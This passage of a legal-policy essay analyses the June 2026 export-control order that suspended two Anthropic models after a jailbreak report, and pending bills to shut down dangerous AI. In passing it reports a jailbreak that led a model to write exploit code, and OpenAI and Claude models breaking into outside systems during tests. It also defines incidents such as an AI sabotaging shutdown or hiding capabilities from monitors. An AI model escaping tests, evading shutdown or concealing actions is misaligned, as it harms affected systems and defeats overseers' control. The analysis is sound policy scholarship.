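The FTC's power over deceptive practices may prove more useful than its power over unfair ones. If a developer falsely told customers that it tested every model for loss of control, the FTC could argue that the claim was misleading and mattered to buyers, without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. This would help enforce promises that companies have already made, but it would not require them to make any. A developer could therefore avoid a deception case by saying less about safety, and the FTC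 would still need another basis for requiring a shutdown procedure.

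## The June 2026 export-control order against two AI models

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. A few hours earlier, the Commerce Department had informed the company by letter that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use either model. Officials feared that people would misuse the models for cyberattacks, not that humans would lose control of them. The case is relevant here because Commerce used an is-informed letter to restrict frontier models without the rulemaking, published findings or cost-benefit analysis that the example rule would need.

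### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in it but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans, whom the restrictions did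 not cover.

Officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports the government's position as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it. Sacks thought the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a last resort.

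Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a much smaller problem. It says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government's motive is also uncertain. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

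On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5.

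Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

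### The two authorities in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, require licenses for exports that could harm national security. An is-informed letter is a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular item. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce had never used one to control access to an AI model.

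Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities that Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the Act that requires Commerce to control the export of emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress approved of using letters in this field.

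But the provision covers only technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. The agencies must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would work, and they must hold a notice and comment period. Commerce can impose an interim control without public comment, but the identification still requires it. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed the process and, if not, why he could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If the government never identified a technology that includes these models, the first authority does not support the order.

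The second authority is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in 2021. The bureau may require a license when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an item for military intelligence in certain countries, or divert it to a military-intelligence agency there. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give such a finding some factual basis.

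But the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian lawyer needed a license just as a Russian intelligence officer did, and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Commerce could answer that Anthropic did not know who its users were, so a Russian agency could have posed as a Canadian law firm. That is a reasonable argument for a broad restriction on customers, but it does not explain the restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees, since an employer knows who its staff are.

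### Whether remote use is an export

Both authorities apply only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when the foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

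When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, they send a prompt and receive an answer, while the source code and model weights stay on the company's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that users abroad get access to a capability, not possession of a technology. The bureau had taken a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, where its position was that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

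Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign staff at the developer.
- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building a cyberattack tool might qualify.
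- **Access to the running model.** Lutnick's order depended on this, and it has the least support in the regulations.

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the second theory can justify the order. Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers from them, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most of the answers also did not exist yet, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

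Commerce's best argument on access is probably distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If a rival can copy much of a model this way, giving access resembles handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good answer for foreigners inside the United States. It is less complete for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. However, someone who only uses a model remotely does not receive its object code.

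The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument is harder to combine with the others, because Anthropic would be saying both that it had published the software to the world and that no user ever received it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent the letter. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat it as a sign that Commerce lacked the power to control remote use. The bill is evidence of what the House believed, but legislators also pass bills to settle a doubt, and a bill passed by only one chamber does not change the law. The bureau's advisory opinions are stronger evidence.

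Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their wording suggests. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". But he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer its legal basis, and he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Commerce could probably require a license before foreign engineers handle the weights of a properly identified model, but its claim to control every foreign user looks much weaker.

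### What the letter avoided

50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts most functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Lutnick therefore did not have to invite comments or publish an explanation, and nobody could use the APA to challenge the order as arbitrary under *State Farm*.

The White House did not have to review the order's costs and benefits, because Executive Order 12866 covers generally applicable rules and this was a letter to one company. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling, but Commerce did not have to estimate what the interruption would cost them or how many cyberattacks it would prevent. The military-intelligence regulation requires the bureau to find an "unacceptable risk", but the bureau does not have to publish its evidence or define "unacceptable". OSHA, by contrast, lost the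 Benzene case despite holding hearings and compiling a long public record.

A court can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an official acted outside the powers Congress granted. The second kind is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such claims a "Hail Mary pass" and said they are available only when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition. A challenger might therefore lose even after persuading a judge that Commerce had misread the word "export".

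*Loper Bright* would help a challenger less than usual, because it rests on the APA's judicial review section, which does not apply here. A judge would probably still interpret the statute independently, since that is a court's ordinary job. Commerce could also ask the court to defer to its reading of "release", a term its own regulations define. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, but only if the reading is considered and does not unfairly surprise the people it affects. Commerce would struggle to meet that test after three advisory opinions that companies had relied on for years.

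The major questions doctrine fits the order in some ways. Commerce used its power in a new way, contradicted its earlier position and claimed control over who may use some of the most valuable products in the economy. But Congress passed the Act in 2018 with emerging technologies in mind and specifically mentioned letters requiring a company to get a license. That is much clearer authority than the EPA had for the Clean Power Plan. In the 2026 tariff case, the justices also left open how far the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. The doctrine would be a greater obstacle if Commerce used export licenses to decide which models Americans may use.

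Judges may also defer more to officials who cite national security. Two rulings in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, neither about export controls, give mixed evidence of this. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for these actions "slim". But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided D.C. Circuit panel found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

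### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the June 12 order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington. Legion is an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

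Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which a 1977 emergency powers law protects from presidential restrictions. Congress barred Commerce from using the provision on emerging technologies, the first of Lutnick's two authorities, against anything the 1977 law protects. Legion can therefore use the argument against that authority, even though the Harvard essay treats the protection as a limit that applies to sanctions but is missing from the export regulations. No court has decided whether an AI model counts as informational material.

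No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The government can argue that the case became moot on June 30, when Legion could use Fable 5 again. Legion's best reply is that a defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct, particularly if the conduct might resume. Legion could cite Lutnick's June 26 letter, in which he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

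The courts may never decide whether the order was lawful, because a developer in Anthropic's position has reason to negotiate instead of suing. It loses revenue every day its models are off, and negotiating will often be faster. It also needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

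The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. A public release could come after the partners' early access.

Trump wrote that nothing in this section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This did not stop Commerce from acting on June 12, because the sentence limits only what officials may do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. The sentence also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

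The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. Biden's 2023 order covered models that could evade human control, but the 2026 order selects models by their hacking ability alone. A model that is very good at deceiving its operators but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the framework, though in practice the most capable models may be good at both.

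Officials had until August 1 to design the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that this would exempt highly capable Chinese models that many American companies use.

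The main evidence for calling the system licensing is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open release, but on June 26, while Fable 5 was still off, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, makes much the same argument.

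"De facto licensing" seems to fairly describe how the government treated the largest developers that summer. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, so it had reason to treat a request as an order. But OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step, and two cases in one month do not show that every later model needed approval.

A Just Security article on the order argued that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That is probably right about a formal system, but if a company simply agrees to a request, there may be no order to challenge. An ethics watchdog has instead sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If it wins, it will get documents but no ruling on whether the system is legal.

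### Speed and the missing standard

The letter's great advantage was speed. Commerce restricted the models three days after their release, whereas notice and comment usually takes months and often years. If the jailbreak had given attackers a powerful new capability, even a month's delay could have allowed permanent damage. Hoefer argues persuasively that a government cannot take back a capability that has already spread, so waiting for proof that the capability is new may mean acting too late.

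Nobody outside the government knows what test Commerce applied. Hoefer describes two possibilities. Commerce might ask whether a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. If so, Anthropic's finding that eight other models could write the same exploit code should have been nearly decisive against the order. Or Commerce might restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. In that case the finding is irrelevant, but Commerce should have restricted the other models as well. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to do so.

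Without a stated test, other developers cannot tell how to avoid a similar order, and the public cannot tell whether this one was a sensible precaution, a mistake or a punishment. People were bound to suspect punishment because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A duty to give reasons makes unequal treatment easier to see, though it does not remove bias. In hypothetical examples, the Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's.

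Withholding a working jailbreak is justified because publishing it would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the standard for restricting a model. Commerce could have acted by letter on June 12 and published its standard a few weeks later. The government already has some of the expertise it needs, since it evaluates frontier models through Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But as Hoefer points out, it has no public rule about which test results lead to which restrictions. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. This would be a useful start, although regulators should be wary of adopting a scale written by the companies it would apply to.

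Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to create a proper process for blocking dangerous models, and several pending bills try to do so. Until one passes, a President worried about loss of control might be tempted to impose the example rule through export licenses. Every frontier developer has foreign users, and most have foreign engineers who work with the weights. Commerce could require a license to serve those users or give those engineers access to the weights, and grant it only to companies that met the rule's requirements.

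This would be fast, and Commerce would not have to show that the rule reduces the annual risk by 1 in 13,000. But the legal argument would be weaker than in June, when Commerce could at least connect cyberattacks to foreign intelligence services that might use the models. A model that escaped from its developer's servers on its own would be dangerous regardless of its users' nationality, and it could escape before any customer had access. A developer could also avoid the license by keeping a model in the United States and letting only American staff work on it, which would not stop the model from escaping.

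## Bills in Congress that would set a legal standard for AI catastrophe

Congress could end most of the disputes over agency power by passing a statute about AI. An agency with express power to require shutdown procedures would not need to rely on a broad reading of the word "product", and it would easily pass the clear-authorization test for major questions. The statute would also set how much danger the agency had to prove. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 set very different standards, and none of them is law as of December 2026.

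Three of the four proposals are bills with backers from both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. The same month, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which he developed with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The fourth is an unfinished draft that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on October 16.

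### An incident that has already happened

Press accounts of the Kill Switch Act suggest that it turns on what a system could do. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* described a power to shut down systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), used similar words. But the phrase "catastrophic harm" appears nowhere in the bill. The Homeland Security Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred", which means one of the following:

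- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

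Most of these require no injury, so the Secretary could act after a near miss. But the Secretary could not act without an incident, even with overwhelming evidence that a system was about to cause severe harm.

The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, and can range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, and disobeying it can cost up to $20 million a day. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no standard of proof or review, so the court would presumably apply the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test.

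The sponsors cited the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the bill's definitions might not cover it. Every kind of covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models were in a test when they escaped. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once a model is inside a real company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a judge would interpret that phrase without deferring to the department. The four Claude break-ins raise the same problem. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task in those cases, which would help a developer argue that they were not loss-of-control scenarios. The sponsors could fix much of this by covering any test that affects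 outside systems.

The bill separately requires the Secretary to issue a rule within 90 days that makes covered companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report covered incidents within 15 days. The Secretary would not have to find any risk first. The shutdown requirement is close to the one in the example rule, but without the testing. Covered companies are those that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems they offer to others, if developing a system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. A model that a developer uses only internally may therefore not be covered.

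### A present or impending risk

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model before anything has gone wrong, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model "evading control" of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". On that wording, the risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away.

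Commerce could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The order could last up to 45 days. During that time the developer could demand a hearing inside the department, where Commerce would have to disclose the information it relied on and show "adequate evidence". A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it by making a new finding. Commerce would have to give written reasons and apply any relevant testing methods it had published.

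Developers could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington under arbitrary-and-capricious review. Before a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of similar length under this bill could begin and end before any judge considered whether Commerce had its facts right.

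In return, developers would be protected from improvised orders, because the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might try to avoid this limit by citing ordinary national security instead, as it could have done with the June export-control order, and a court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

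Anthropic's draft uses similar harm thresholds but requires a judge's approval before the government can block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block the model. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, and that the draft's findings section is empty and its penalty amounts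 are still in brackets or blank.

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). When experts disagree, a judge who found the lower of two credible estimates slightly more convincing could therefore refuse the order, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce adopt the higher one if it explained why.

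### Testing without a finding of harm

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids the problem of proof by requiring tests first. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control, and within 360 days would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

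The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it might cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French, since the chatbot "behaves contrary to its instruction". This breadth does little harm because the definition only determines what the department studies. The department would report the test results but would have no express power to reject a model that performed badly. It could still delay a release by asking for more material, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test.

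| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | Computing power used in training |
| Probability required | None, but the incident must have happened | "Foreseeable and material" | No number | None |
| Who must prove it | Homeland Security makes the determination | Commerce, at a hearing in the department | Commerce, in court | Nobody has to prove danger |
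| Evidence | Not specified | "Adequate evidence", written reasons, and published test methods if any | A detailed case from Commerce, with an evaluator's assessment | Test results, for reports to Congress |
| Does cost matter? | Only through proportionality | Not in the finding for an order | Yes, the court considers the harm of blocking | No |
| Review | D.C. Circuit | Trial court, final orders only | A court decides before any order | Ordinary APA review |

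### Possible, unreasonable or imminent

In the example rule, the catastrophe would kill one million people, and experts put its annual probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

| Wording | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Capable of" catastrophic harm | Met | Met |
| "Unreasonable risk" | Met if the rule removes more than about 8% of the risk | Not met |
| "Present or impending" and "material" risk | Probably met | Doubtful |
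| "Imminent", if the harm must be close | Not met | Not met |

"Capable of" requires only that the catastrophe be possible, so even the lowest probability estimate would satisfy it. A statute with that trigger would leave the agency to decide almost everything else and would also cover many ordinary technologies.

If "imminent" refers to the harm, it is at the other extreme. Even at the high estimate, the chance of the catastrophe in any 45-day period is about 1 in 8,100, and no judge would call that imminent without specific evidence about a particular model. The FRONTIER Act's definition makes the word much less demanding, so the dispute would be over whether the risk is "material". Commerce could cite securities law. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A 1 in 1,000 chance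 of a million deaths should pass that test. Developers would argue that the bill requires a higher probability because it refers to a risk that the model "will" contribute to the harm.

The workplace safety statute's definition of imminence suits a fast-moving danger better than a fixed number of days. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove them. Under a similar definition for AI, a danger would be imminent if a model could cause the disaster before a normal rulemaking or lawsuit finished.

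The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations to assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This resembles an "unreasonable risk" test, but under that test the question is whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose that one model accounted for the entire risk at the high estimate, an expected loss of $13 billion a year, and brought benefits worth $20 billion. It would pass the Act's test even if its developer had refused to spend $1 billion on precautions that would remove most of the risk. This seems to be a flaw, which Congress could correct by also requiring an assessment of whether further precautions would be worth their cost.

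### Nondelegation after Consumers' Research

A statute can plainly authorize a rule and still be unconstitutional if it gives the agency no intelligible principle to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for this reason since the 1930s, and it declined again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a charge that the FCC collects from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, held that the policy and its limits were clear enough because Congress had told the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the program and had described the services it should support. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, thought Congress had handed over its power to tax.

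By that standard, an instruction to prevent "catastrophic harm" from AI would probably be enough, at least if Congress also specified which companies the agency could regulate and what it could order them to do. The Court has accepted vaguer phrases, including "public interest". But it expects more guidance when the power is broader, so a bare power to take any action against catastrophic AI risk would be easier to challenge. The word "feasible" would also be easier to challenge, for the reason Rehnquist gave in the Benzene case. A definition with numbers, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion, would remove most of the doubt.

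The weakest provision in the bills is probably the Kill Switch Act's requirement that the Secretary update the definitions of the companies and technology the Act covers each year. The Secretary must consider several factors, plus any others he or she finds relevant, but the bill does not say what the new definitions should achieve. The power to issue shutdown orders is easier to defend because it depends on a factual finding. Gorsuch himself accepted in an earlier dissent that Congress may make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds.

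The FRONTIER Act gives clearer guidance on its thresholds. Commerce would have to set them to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, but it could only raise them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

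Private evaluators raise a related question, because Congress cannot hand government power to a private organisation. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated the amounts the FCC needed, and the Court approved this because the FCC kept the final decision. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft should pass this test, since evaluators would report on a model but could not block it.

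### Speech, trade secrets and emergency powers

The First Amendment could also limit a licensing law. Developers could argue that forbidding them to release a model without a license is a prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids speech in advance, which courts presume unconstitutional. A 1999 Ninth Circuit panel decision gives them some support. It treated encryption source code as expression and an export license for it as a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The argument is strongest for a researcher who wants to publish a model's weights for study. It is weaker for a company selling access to a system that can break into computers, because the government would be regulating what the system does rather than the ideas it expresses. A court would probably accept a narrow order against a model that evaded control, but would be much more suspicious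 if officials could refuse a license because they disliked a model's answers. Courts would also want prompt judicial review, which makes the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on lawsuits risky even though constitutional claims could go ahead.

If the government demands a developer's model weights and code, the developer could bring a property claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing but has no general confidentiality rule. Adding such a rule would reduce the legal risk and the danger that someone steals the weights from the government.

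The FRONTIER Act would limit the President to the bill's procedure, but a president who believed that a model was about to cause a disaster might claim constitutional power to act outside it. Courts give such claims the least weight when Congress has forbidden the action, but they might hesitate to stop a president during a real emergency.

### How hard it should be to stop a model

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defends a demanding standard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He calls the power to halt a model substantial and wants courts to guard it against abuse, but says the bar must not be so high that the government can never use the power. His concern about abuse is reasonable, given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026. An official who can switch off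 a company's main product for weeks on weak evidence can also extract favours by threatening to do so. Mistakes can also do harm, because an order like the one in June can cut off users around the world.

Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power but thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Losing control of a powerful AI system may be irreversible, whereas a company can switch a model back on. Hashim reports a narrower criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. That omission is hard to defend, since a judge needs to weigh both possible mistakes.

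A rough calculation supports part of each position. If a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year, blocking it for 45 days costs about $1.2 billion. With a million deaths valued at $13 trillion, the order is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by at least about 1 in 10,500. A court that required proof that disaster was likely would refuse many orders well worth their cost. But if the high estimate were right and this one model accounted for all the risk, the chance of catastrophe in any 45 days would already be 1 in 8,100, which is above that threshold. Officials who believed that estimate could justify blocking the model in every period without any new evidence.

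A sensible trigger would therefore require evidence about the particular model, such as a failed shutdown test, but not proof that a catastrophe was likely. Cimino compares his approach to urgent workplace safety cases, in which a judge can issue an order without first hearing from the employer, but only for up to five days. A similar order for AI would let the government act quickly and bring in a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act does. Five days may be too short to test a frontier model properly, so the judge would need power to extend the order while the tests continued.

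The quality of the evidence would depend on the evaluators. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits because they would not need a license. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a license and would let Commerce revoke it. This seems an important advantage, because a lenient evaluator could leave the government with no evidence to present in court.

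### After the November 2026 elections

Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms will change who controls committees and schedules votes, but it may affect these three bills less than most because each already has support from both parties. President Trump can still veto them. His June 2026 order on AI testing disclaimed mandatory licensing, and he might object to the FRONTIER Act's limits on his own power to restrict models.

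The hardest bargaining will probably be over state laws. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on how developers disclose and report catastrophic risks, including parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Cimino says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not restrain regulation. Hashim answers that stronger state laws are coming and that the incidents of summer 2026 have made stronger federal laws possible. Safety advocates, in Hashim's view, therefore have less reason to trade state powers for a weak national standard. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise its draft's wording on state laws (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

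The Kill Switch Act avoids this dispute because it leaves state AI laws alone. It is also short enough for Congress to attach to a larger bill. If it passed with its current definitions, Homeland Security would have clear authority to require a working shutdown procedure, but might not be able to order a shutdown after an incident like the one that prompted the bill.
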